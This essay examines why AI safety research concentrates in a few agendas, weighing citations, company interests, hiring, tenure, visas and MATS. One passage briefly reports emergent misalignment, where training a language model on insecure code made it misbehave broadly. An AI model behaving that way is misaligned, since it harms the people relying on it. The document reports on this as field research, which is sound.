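Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He was therefore not following a popular topic. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, more than a year before the paper that received most of the attention, though he was one of its authors. He doesn't seem to have been chasing citations, but this is only one person's career, and his own account of it.

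OpenAI also had a commercial reason to develop RLHF before Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper had any citations. Most of the prompts used in the paper came from customers already trying an earlier version of the model. Citations to the paper therefore can't explain why OpenAI took up the method, but they could have influenced researchers elsewhere.

We can't tell from the timing why those researchers moved to RLHF. A project inspired by the March 2022 paper could easily have taken until 2023 to produce a paper, and by then ChatGPT had also inspired new projects. One widely reported estimate gave ChatGPT 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Companies now had a strong reason to hire people who understood RLHF and pay them well, and it was clear that the method worked. Citations rose over the same period. A researcher who moved to RLHF in early 2023 might have wanted citations, a well-paid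 job or a method that worked, or just found the problem interesting.

In early 2023 the paper's citation count was still fairly modest, while ChatGPT was already famous. The first people to move after ChatGPT's release therefore had better evidence of commercial demand than of citations. But they could have guessed that a method behind such a popular product would soon be widely cited, so they too may have moved partly for citations.

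Comparing company researchers with academics might help, since companies have less reason to judge their staff by citations. If both groups moved to RLHF equally quickly, citations would look less important. However, company researchers also had better access to large models and computing power, which could have made them move faster regardless of citations. Comparing academics whose universities weigh citations differently would be more informative, because they would have similar resources and would all have seen ChatGPT succeed.

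## Why safety research is concentrated in a few topics

About three-quarters of AI safety papers at the main machine learning conferences belong to four agendas. Researchers might choose the agendas that bring the most citations, but they might also be looking for easier problems, better jobs or encouraging results. No published dataset seems to give citations per paper for each agenda, so we can't test the citation explanation directly. The rival explanations imply different patterns in who works on what, and some fit the available evidence better.

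### Papers by agenda

The 2026 classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers to a single agenda. Silva and Oduro did the same for 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences. The table shows the largest agendas and some of the smallest.

| Agenda | 2026 classification | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
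| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |

Adversarial robustness researchers try to make models withstand inputs designed to mislead them. Safeguards are filters and monitors that surround a model. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

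The four largest agendas in the 2026 classification make up 73% of its papers, and the same four make up 78% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's. The counts for small agendas are much less reliable. For example, for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, one count is five times the other.

In Silva and Oduro's figures, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers on the topic rose from 6 to 8. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew from 28 papers to 1,274. There is no sign in these figures that agent foundations researchers left, so the open question is why so few newcomers chose the topic.

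It is also unclear whether the field as a whole has narrowed. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew. But in the 2026 classification, adversarial robustness was the largest agenda from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The results probably differ because Silva and Oduro leave out robustness research on older image models. There were also so few safety papers in 2020 that a few papers could change the shares considerably.

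### Work that conferences miss

Conference counts leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, which some research agendas depend on more than others. The 2026 classification includes nine papers on control since 2019. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which includes preprints and forum posts, lists 22 pieces of work on control and related safety arguments in one annual edition. OpenAI publishes much of its safety work in the reports that accompany its models, which are now about 60 pages each.

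Classifying each paper under one agenda can also hide small agendas. A study of whether a monitor catches a model sabotaging its task could count as control, monitoring or red-teaming. Similarly, more than five conference papers may have used model organisms, even if only five were classified under that agenda.

Still, publication habits don't explain all of the concentration. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment" (repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs, mostly through training) and 5 to 50 work on control. These are rough guesses, but they imply that at least ten times as many people work on alignment training as on control. The ratio in conference papers is about 50 to 1.

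### Research on racial harm

Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether research on harm to Black people had grown as fast as AI safety research, and found that it hadn't. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 and stayed at 5–7% of ethics research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

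This result depends partly on definitions. Silva and Oduro told their model to classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this, so they also examined the papers' wording. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented the harm as an ethics issue, even though it came from methods meant to make models safer.

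Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to the field's intellectual roots, drawing on Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats white, wealthy men as if they represented all of humanity. On this view, safety researchers think of catastrophe as a threat to everyone and classify harm to a particular group as mere bias.

Research methods may also contribute. About 94% of safety papers used automated measurements and only about 1% used data from human participants. Among the 77 papers that named Black communities, 21% used participants and 19% studied systems already in use. Both kinds of study usually take longer than running a benchmark. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 69% of ethics papers also used automated measurements, and safety researchers could have used them to test for racial bias.

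Citation incentives might have discouraged safety researchers from writing race-focused papers, but Silva and Oduro didn't collect citation counts. If those papers have as many citations as safety papers of the same age, a shortage of citations couldn't explain why safety researchers avoid the subject.

### Company and university priorities

Strauss and colleagues, in their comparison of AI companies and universities, found that company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment training and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from the universities. Both groups published little about the risks of products already in use. Keyword searches for subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion matched only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. (A keyword search will miss papers that use other terms, so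 the true shares are probably higher.)

Strauss and colleagues' figures show no sign that companies choose what to publish based on citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations overall, about 194 if they matched the finance keywords and about 138 if they matched the medical ones, but the companies published only about nine papers on each of these two subjects. They published 24 on accuracy, which covers problems such as made-up facts and coding errors, and these averaged about 40 citations. With so few finance and medical papers, one or two highly cited ones could account for the high averages, and the accuracy papers may have fewer citations because they are newer.

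Commercial interests explain the pattern better than citations or the difficulty of the research, because neither of those would predict the difference between what companies and universities publish. The universities published 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies overall, and about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation, but only 1.2 times as many on accuracy. Customers notice wrong answers, so a company can profit from preventing them. A company that shows its own product spreading misinformation may be sued.

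These interests can also influence people outside the companies through jobs and pay. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have interpretability teams, but none lists a team for agent foundations. A student who wants to work at one of these companies has a good reason to choose interpretability, regardless of how often its papers are cited. One forum post about researchers' incentives estimated that a student who chooses a doctorate over an entry-level software job could lose $440,000 over five years. Pay doesn't explain every small agenda, though. DeepMind and Anthropic both have control teams, but control still has few conference papers, perhaps because it is so new.

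Access to models might also matter. Academics can study interpretability on small models that anyone can download, but they can't examine how millions of people use a commercial chatbot. Companies have that data, yet they published proportionally less research on products in use than universities did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if access were the main constraint. Companies may study the risks of these products privately, as Strauss and colleagues report that they are increasingly keeping research internal. Access also can't explain why agent foundations is so small, because that research requires no models.

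Strauss and colleagues also blame the belief that future AI systems could cause human extinction, which they say draws attention away from present harms. This belief has certainly influenced the companies' plans for managing risk, but few conference papers reflect it. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks combined, or 1.3% of safety research. If fear of catastrophe were the main influence on topic choice, there should be many more papers on these topics.

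### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that the field rewards work on easy problems whether or not they matter. He compares researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers with a few months of funding. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate between AI systems and soon has some small results. Bob and his funders feel that he is making progress, so he continues, although it is hard to tell whether his work will ever prevent a disaster. After many such cases, most of the people left in the field work on problems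 like Bob's, where results are easy to see.

Wentworth adds that researchers "flinch" from hard problems: when they see no obvious place to start, they turn to something easier and then justify the choice. He also thinks company leaders prefer accounts of safety that let them keep racing to build powerful AI. He suggests recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

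This selection can happen much faster than selection by citations. Bob's funders judge him within months, before his papers could collect many citations. If Wentworth is right, we would expect beginners to concentrate on the same agendas even where nobody counts citations. But quick results also make papers easier to publish, so Wentworth's argument and the citation explanation predict similar totals of conference papers.

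One later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible, because researchers should consider where they can make progress. Wentworth partly allows for this, since he says the easy problems could be the right ones. He doesn't try to show in the post that they are the wrong ones, and refers readers to earlier essays instead. This is a serious limitation, because the mechanism he describes could be operating without doing any harm.

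Other critics questioned whether the hard problems are as clear as Wentworth suggests. Theorists disagree about what they are, and one commenter thought researchers had wasted as much effort persisting with failed theories as on easy problems. Another commenter doubted Wentworth's account of recruitment. Wentworth blames university clubs that bring in fairly typical science undergraduates, but only about 20% of recent participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, were undergraduates.

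The reviewer also cited a point by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, that most work in many fields is poor and a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, and that in alignment the most popular work was the poor work. He made an exception for interpretability, because he thought that most of it was bad but that it might solve the main problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. His argument therefore applies less well to interpretability, the largest agenda, than to alignment training.

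A second reviewer found his account of selection and flinching insightful, but thought people with good judgement could also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

### What experts consider important

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on whether researchers crowd into easy or unimportant areas. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate areas of AI safety and security, 53 did so. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress).

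| Area | Importance | Tractability | Largest number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of deception and scheming | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Eliciting what a model knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
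| Defence against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Interpretability of features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

Alice's topic was rated slightly more important and Bob's slightly more tractable, which fits Wentworth's story. But the differences are far too small to mean much with so few ratings.

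Other ratings fit his argument less well. The respondents rated dangerous-capability evaluations, control and model organisms more tractable than several crowded areas, yet these topics have few conference papers. They also rated embedded agency less important than most of the evaluation topics, so they don't seem to share his view that the field has neglected its most important theoretical problems.

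O'Brien and colleagues asked what additional money could achieve, whereas Wentworth is concerned with how easily a newcomer can produce something to show. An area could be easy to publish in but offer little progress for another $10 million. Jailbreak research may get a low score because many people have already done the easy parts. The two-year period O'Brien and colleagues used also puts long-term theory at a disadvantage.

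The respondents chose which areas to rate and may have favoured their own. The low rating for features and circuits also doesn't apply to interpretability as a whole. Respondents disagreed strongly about that area, and they gave work on validating and applying interpretability methods 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability. Still, if the ratings are roughly right, researchers are not choosing topics only by how much good they could do. Citations could be one reason, along with ease of publication and the availability of jobs.

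### Approval from senior researchers

Newcomers may also choose agendas that leading safety researchers approve of. This would be easy to confuse with an effect of citations, because well-known researchers often write highly cited papers. But if newcomers are responding to approval, an agenda should lose people when its leaders abandon it, even if its papers are still well cited.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that pioneered agent foundations, became extremely pessimistic about solving alignment. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought this led many people to conclude that any similar approach must be hopeless. This is plausible, but we can't check it using a handful of conference papers a year, especially since much of the research appeared on forums.

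Approval from safety leaders should also matter most to members of the safety community, where researchers, mentors and funders often know one another. But most recent safety papers at the main conferences seem to come from researchers outside that community, so such approval is unlikely to directly explain most of the concentration. It could still have an indirect effect if outsiders take up agendas that leading safety researchers have already made popular.

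### Progress and setbacks

Researchers may crowd into an agenda because its methods work. If so, they should leave when the methods fail, even if papers on them still attract citations. One example is sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that break a model's internal activity into features people may be able to understand. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using them on practical tasks and announced that it would give the tools lower priority.

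Some interpretability researchers now use simpler tools on specific problems, such as detecting hidden goals, and test whether the tools help. They no longer aim for a complete account of how a model works. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* calls this approach pragmatic. DeepMind's decision shows that results can change what a team works on. But its researchers work for a company, so they may find it easier to give up a popular method than a PhD student who needs citations would.

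New discoveries can attract people just as quickly. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in many other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 17 pieces of work on it and estimates that 10 to 50 people study it full time. The early papers will probably be well cited, so people who joined for citations would have behaved much like people who joined because the finding was surprising and important.

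Popularity can also lag well behind progress. Gao pointed out that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that when an influential paper on how performance improves with scale first came out, hardly anyone noticed it. Researchers who chose topics by current citation counts would have been slow to join either line of work. A small safety agenda could be overlooked in the same way today, although most small agendas will probably never become important.

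## University hiring and promotion

Most written promotion policies don't mention citations, but most of the professors who answered a 2023 survey said they consider citations when judging candidates. Universities therefore probably reward citations, though how much is hard to tell. The effect on AI safety academics also depends on the comparison group. The average safety paper looks well cited next to AI research as a whole, but a paper on a small theoretical agenda may not.

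### Written promotion criteria

*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Of these, 314 came from 190 academic institutions and 218 from 58 government agencies. Members and alumni of the Global Young Academy, a society of early-career researchers, found the documents through their own contacts between 2016 and 2023. Lim and colleagues recorded which of 30 criteria each policy mentioned. The table gives some of their results.

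| Criterion | Share of policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Teaching | 93% |
| Research funding | 79% |
| Mentoring | 75% |
| Patents | 63% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Impact on society | 53% |
| Whether journals appear in recognised indexes | 43% |
| Citations | 27% |

Lim and colleagues weighted these shares by giving each country a weight proportional to its number of researchers, then dividing that weight equally among the organisations they had sampled there. The 27% for citations is therefore an estimate of the share of researchers who face such a policy. Ten countries have 72% of the researchers, so a few countries have a large influence on the estimate. The American policies came from only 17 organisations, so each one represents a seventeenth of all researchers in the United States.

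The evidence for regional differences was weak. In the Global South, 95% of policies used at least one quantitative measure of research, compared with 84% in the Global North. Qualitative measures, such as a reader's judgement of a paper, appeared in 61% of policies in the South and 83% in the North. Neither difference was statistically significant on the usual test. Lim and colleagues also analysed which criteria tend to appear together, and found heavier reliance on output metrics in the Global South and in upper-middle-income countries, but these differences were no longer significant when they left out the ten countries with the most researchers. National policies mentioned citations more often than institutional ones (33% against 26%), though this could also be due to chance.

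Publication counts appear in more than twice as many policies as citations do, and they may steer researchers toward different topics. Bao and colleagues found that when deep learning came to dominate machine learning, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work had lower citation ranks but published more papers at the main conferences. A committee that counts papers might therefore reward a safety researcher for staying with an unfashionable topic.

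A committee can still use citations when the written policy doesn't mention them. Lim and colleagues recorded only whether each criterion appeared, not how much weight it had. They also excluded documents that relied on vague terms such as "excellence in research", which leave committees the most freedom to choose their own evidence. However, policies covering about 11% of candidates warn against misusing publication and citation metrics. The data cover the last major promotion in an academic career, so they are only a rough guide to how departments hire recent PhD graduates.

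### What professors look at

*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey emailed in May 2023 to more than 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most of those who replied said they consider citations when evaluating candidates for hiring or promotion. The survey found no evidence of a difference between disciplines.

Only 574 people replied, less than 2% of those surveyed, and people with strong views on citations may have been more likely to answer. A university that considers citations could also be doing anything from glancing at a candidate's total to applying a firm cut-off. The survey is fairly good evidence that leading universities consider citations in hiring, but poor evidence of how often citations decide who gets the job.

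Among those who considered citations, more than 60% got the figures mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work. It was especially popular in the computational sciences, in which Ibrahim and colleagues included computer science, mathematics and engineering. Google Scholar's popularity probably helps safety researchers, who publish much of their work as preprints. It counts citations from preprints, while Scopus, another database, covers only sources that an advisory board has selected. Ibrahim and colleagues checked five ordinary authors and found that their citation counts in their best years were on average 43% lower in Scopus than in Google Scholar.

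A Google Scholar profile shows a researcher's total citations, h-index and i10-index, which is the number of their papers with at least ten citations. None of these figures is adjusted for field or topic. A professor who opens the profile has to judge whether 800 citations is a lot, probably by comparing the researcher with other applicants or current members of the department.

The figures are also easy to inflate. Ibrahim and colleagues invented an author, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under that name, and had the papers cite one another. On Google Scholar, the author then had 380 citations and an h-index of 19, slightly above the level Hirsch suggested might be typical for a full professor of physics. The researchers later bought the author 50 more citations from a company that sells them. A serious candidate would be foolish to try this, since anyone who opened the papers would see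 that they were worthless, but citing one's own work more often is much less risky.

### Computer science departments

Computer scientists' citation records are easier to find than they used to be. *Faculty citation measures are highly correlated with peer assessment of computer science* (2017) found Google Scholar profiles for 71% of 4,728 computer science professors. *Scholar Ranking 2023* (2023), which ranks departments by their professors' citations, found profiles for 90% of 5,574. In both cases, professors without a profile tended to have fewer citations.

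The title of the 2017 paper indicates that departments whose professors have many citations tend to have good reputations among other academics. A department that wants to rise in the rankings might therefore prefer well-cited candidates, even if nobody on the committee thinks citations measure quality. The correlation doesn't show that departments do this. Good researchers may attract both citations and admiration, and a famous department can recruit people who already have many citations.

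Besides citations, a machine learning committee is likely to look for papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, especially when judging new graduates, whose work has had little time to be cited. Safety research has grown rapidly at these conferences, which suggests that a safety researcher can now build a conventional publication record without leaving the field. This is harder for researchers working on the smallest agendas, such as agent foundations.

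Committees also read confidential letters from senior researchers. The writer can explain why a paper matters despite having few citations, and may compare the candidate with others in the same specialty. This should help a safety researcher whose work the committee doesn't understand, if the committee trusts the writer. But someone on a small agenda has fewer senior people to ask, and the writers can look up citations too. In Italian economics, expert commissions favoured candidates in popular fields even when the official scores were equal, so letters and expert judgement may be similarly biased.

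### Accounts by safety academics

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, took a tenure-track post at the University of Cambridge in about 2021. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), he explained why he preferred it to a job in industry. He liked managing people and developing ideas more than coding, and thought a professor could speak out more freely than an employee of a technology company. Tenure also offered better job security. He didn't mention citations as an attraction or a drawback of academic life.

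Krueger's main argument was that academics train more researchers. He guessed that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. If that is roughly right, a department that appoints one professor over another also influences what perhaps ten future researchers learn, so any bias towards popular topics would spread. One commenter disagreed about how the field would grow, expecting more growth to come from good research that gives other people problems to work on.

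However, supervisors don't always pass on their own topics. In *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, an interview from Krueger's time at Cambridge, the interviewer notes that he had no single alignment agenda and tried to let his seven PhD students direct their own research. A group run like this could sustain several agendas, though the students would still have to consider what future employers want.

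About a year into the job, Krueger acknowledged that academia gives researchers incentives to work on less relevant topics. He thought it might be worth going along with them to some extent to get a faculty post. But he also said that publishing safety research at leading conferences was becoming easier, and he saw a good chance that safety would be a good career choice for an academic within about five years. The growth in conference papers since then fits his prediction, but it doesn't show whether universities are hiring more safety researchers.

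Another researcher agreed with him that academics could publish on more subjects than people in the safety community assumed. People had often told this researcher that a subject was unpublishable, but it usually just took more work to explain the idea and justify the claims. The researcher also thought that computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, and that machine learning reviewers put too much emphasis on new algorithms and so undervalued careful tests and studies of how existing systems fail. If so, peer review would favour alignment training, which often produces new methods, over evaluations and agent foundations, even before any citations were counted.

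Krueger did not think the alternatives to academia were much better. Companies have an incentive to build things whether or not they should, and he had heard that personality and celebrity had too much influence on which work the online alignment community valued. A reader added that, without agreed standards, people there could gain status by inventing terms and winning insiders' approval. Safety researchers who leave academia may therefore escape the pressure of citation counts but still feel pressure to follow fashion.

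Competition for academic jobs is severe, so even a small preference for well-cited candidates could matter. Krueger was willing to move anywhere in the world and would have accepted a university ranked between 50th and 100th. A commenter on his post pointed out that people who fail to get a tenure-track job can often become research scientists in industry, because the two paths require much the same preparation. That option limits how far university hiring can narrow the field, but less so for agendas such as agent foundations, for which the leading companies list no teams.

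The evidence in this section comes largely from one successful academic and the people who replied to him online. Someone who chose an unpopular safety topic and never got a university job might describe the incentives differently.

Krueger's later career gives a little more evidence. MATS's *David Krueger*, a profile page, lists him as Assistant Professor in Robust, Reasoning, and Responsible AI at the University of Montreal. CIFAR's *David Krueger* records that this Canadian research organisation appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2025, and describes his work as reducing extinction risk. Working on that subject didn't prevent him from getting either position.

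A post reserved for AI safety would change the competition, because every applicant would be a safety researcher. Krueger's job title is broader. Someone who makes image classifiers more reliable, or language models better at reasoning, could plausibly hold the same title. Who is on the shortlist therefore matters more than how the title is worded. If a "responsible AI" post attracts mostly well-cited language model researchers, a safety theorist may be no better off than in an open competition.

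### The comparison group

A department with a vacancy in machine learning will normally compare a safety researcher with all the other machine learning applicants. This is often an advantage at present. ETO's averages for 2018–2023 were 16 citations for an AI article and 28 for a safety article. A safety paper with 20 citations therefore scores

20 / 16 = 1.25

against all AI research, but

20 / 28 ≈ 0.71

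against safety research. The same paper is above average in one comparison and below average in the other. (A proper calculation would also use papers from the same year.)

Comparing safety researchers only with one another would therefore lower the average safety researcher's score. It wouldn't help small agendas either. Suppose a paper on agent foundations has 5 citations and the average for its topic is 4. It scores 0.31 against all AI research and only 0.18 against safety research, where it is compared with popular work on interpretability and language models. Only a comparison within agent foundations, where it scores 1.25, would show that it has more citations than average for its topic.

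The comparison group also determines whether moving from safety to language models would raise a researcher's citation score. In ETO's American data, articles averaged 34 citations for AI as a whole, 48 for safety and 80 for language models. Compared with all AI research, the average safety article scores about 1.4 and the average language model article about 2.4. If a committee compared each article only with its own category, both would score 1, and the average researcher would gain nothing by moving. Even under the broad comparison, a particular researcher who moved might gain much less than these averages suggest.

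Normalising citation counts by discipline doesn't remove the advantage of fast-growing topics, because the discipline's average also includes shrinking ones. Sjögårde and Didegah expect that normalising within narrower groups would reduce this advantage, since papers on the same topic benefit from similar growth.

But averages for small groups are unstable. Suppose an agenda has 20 papers from one year and they average 10 citations, so that a paper with 20 citations scores 2. If one of the other papers becomes famous and reaches 1,000 citations while the remaining 19 still average 10, the group's average rises to

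(19 × 10 + 1,000) / 20 = 59.5

and the score of the paper with 20 citations falls to 0.34, though nothing about it has changed. In a group of 2,000 papers, the same famous paper would raise the average only from 10 to about 10.5, and the score would fall from 2 to 1.9.

Evaluators could avoid this by ranking papers instead of dividing by an average, because a famous paper can push the others down by only one place. But ranks are crude in small groups. Silva and Oduro found only eight papers on agent foundations in 2025, so rising one place would move a paper an eighth of the scale. If people rarely cite a small agenda because its work is poor, comparing its papers only with one another will also make the best of them look excellent. Sjögårde and Didegah warn about this too, and add that choosing a separate set of similar papers for each paper has much the same drawbacks, since those sets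 are usually small.

Another method gives each citation less weight if the citing paper has a long reference list. Sjögårde and Didegah say its effect on growing topics is unclear. In the simplest case, it would leave their advantage in place. Suppose a topic grows from N papers to rN, each new paper gives c references to the earlier batch, and each reference counts as 1/c. The earlier papers then share

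rN × c × (1/c) = rN

units of credit, or r each. Papers in a topic that doubles still get twice as much credit as papers in a steady one. The method corrects for long reference lists, which was Olszewski's concern, but not for growth.

Few hiring committees are likely to calculate any of this, but they can get much of the benefit of a narrow comparison by asking someone who knows the candidate's research agenda whether the best papers on it usually have 30 citations or 3,000.

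### Before and after tenure

In the United States, a new professor usually has a fixed number of years to earn tenure, a nearly permanent job, and otherwise has to leave. Any pressure to collect citations should be strongest during those years. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the publications of 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before they got tenure to five years after. All of them got tenure between 2012 and 2015.

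On average, researchers who received tenure published more each year until just before they received it. Their output then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and fell in subjects such as mathematics and economics. They were more likely to write a "hit", a paper among the 5% most cited in its subfield and year, before tenure than after it. Their later work was more novel, in that it combined earlier research in more unusual ways.

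We would expect these results if people play safe until they have tenure and then take more risks. But luck could also explain the drop in hits. Universities give tenure to people who have done well, and some of those people will have been lucky. Their luck usually wouldn't last, so they would write fewer hits afterwards even if they never changed how they worked. Tripodi and colleagues call their findings correlational, and novelty rose without an obvious break at the time of tenure.

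About two-thirds of these academics started at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third gave one up. Some of this would probably have happened without tenure, since researchers often pick up new interests over five years. Almost all of them continued with at least one earlier topic, so tenure seems to lead people to add to their research more than to start again. A safety researcher who moved to a popular topic to get tenure, intending to return later, might well still be working on that topic years afterwards.

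After tenure, the roughly 5,000 academics who started new topics wrote highly cited papers more often on those topics than on their old ones, so trying something new didn't generally mean giving up citations. But the study didn't record whether the new topics were growing, so we can't tell whether these people were moving toward popular topics or away from them. It also leaves out everyone who was refused tenure, so it can't show whether people working on unpopular topics were refused more often.

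For AI safety, the freedom that comes with tenure may also arrive too late. Some of the academics Tripodi and colleagues studied got tenure as little as six years after their doctorates, while others took 14. Even on the fastest of these timelines, someone who finishes a doctorate in 2026 would get tenure in 2032. Krueger thought academia was clearly the better choice unless one was quite confident that powerful AI would arrive very soon. A researcher who does expect that has little reason to spend six years building a conventional record to gain freedom afterwards.

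Some academics can avoid the tenure track. Krueger noted that Cambridge allows researchers in other posts to supervise students and run their own groups, often with no teaching. These jobs have less prestige and security, and the researchers who hold them depend more on reliable outside funding. The pressure then comes from funders, who may or may not care about citations.

### Visas

Foreign researchers may have another reason to collect citations. The United States offers permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability". Applicants without a major international award must provide at least three of ten types of evidence, such as scholarly articles and original contributions of major significance. Immigration officials accept citations as supporting evidence, especially when an applicant's work has many compared with other work in the field.

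The comparison group matters here too. An applicant whose papers average 20 citations would do better to describe their field as artificial intelligence than as AI safety. Officials can reject that description, but the applicant still has more control over the comparison group than a job candidate does, because a hiring committee already knows who else has applied.

The incentive is probably strongest for PhD students and recent graduates who want to stay in the country and can't rely on an employer to sponsor them. They need citations within a few years, which makes a busy topic more attractive than one where recognition comes slowly. But they can also use other evidence, such as letters from experts and their work reviewing papers, and the pressure should ease once they have permanent residence. The ordinary H-1B work visa depends on the job and the applicant's qualifications, not on citations,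 so many foreign academics can take a post without meeting this test.

Comparing foreign and American students in the same departments would help show whether visa rules affect topic choice. If foreign students moved to fast-growing topics more often, and the gap closed after they obtained permanent residence, the rules would be a likely cause. If the gap remained, that would suggest another cause, such as differences in what the two groups studied before they enrolled.

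## Fellowships and jobs at safety organisations

AI safety organisations outside universities mostly choose people through tests, work trials and recommendations from trusted colleagues. Their published criteria include research experience and sometimes papers, but hardly ever citations. This weakens the case that citations steer this part of the field. Researchers with unusual agendas may still struggle to get fellowships and jobs, because it can be hard to find anyone to vouch for them when their work puzzles a small, well-connected group.

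### A small and close community

AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. This estimate comes from a list of organisations and guesses about how many of their staff work on safety. It leaves out people who study safety in ordinary university departments or company teams, and it counts at least one non-profit twice. Arb Research's guess that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone suggests that the technical figure is too low.

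On the same estimate, technical staff has grown about 21% a year, while the number of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences doubled in 2025. This fits the earlier evidence that most of those papers come from people with no visible link to the dedicated safety community.

People in the AI safety community tend to know one another. Transformer reports that most of the community's organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends or partners at other safety organisations or at the AI companies. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger.

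*What holds AI safety together?*, a project by social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship among the 1,815 authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of them belonged to a single network, so a chain of co-authors connected almost any two. This overstates how close they are, since one company paper with a hundred authors links all hundred. The students also picked the papers by hand, starting from landmark papers and reading lists, which favours well-connected people.

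Their affiliation data are more informative. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the people who did most to connect otherwise separate groups. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. A recommendation from one of them could probably improve a candidate's chances with several employers.

The MATS training programme strongly influences who joins this community. In autumn 2025, MATS counted more than 200 former fellows working on AI safety or security at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. That would be nearly a fifth of the 1,100, or less if 1,100 is an underestimate. MATS has also published far more than most employers about how it chooses people.

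### The citations MATS advertises

MATS places fellows with experienced mentors for about three months, and many stay for another 6 to 12 months. When it invited applications in autumn 2025, it advertised more than 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an organisational h-index of 32. It gave the h-index as 37 a few months later, and by November 2026 it was advertising more than 215 publications, 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59.

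This is citation-based evaluation, but of a programme, for applicants and donors, and the measures are generous. An organisation's h-index almost never falls, and it tends to rise with every new cohort even if the research gets no better. Average citations per paper also rose, from about 45 to about 79, but the earlier papers had had another year to collect citations. Fellows also write papers with mentors from the leading AI companies, whose work would attract citations anyway.

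If MATS wants these figures to keep rising, it has a reason to prefer mentors who work on popular topics. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, told Haimes, the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that citations are a good measure of academic impact, but he listed them among several rough checks on the programme's work, along with the jobs that fellows get and the organisations they start. He would like experts to compare papers in pairs to produce a ranking like chess ratings, but MATS hasn't built such a system.

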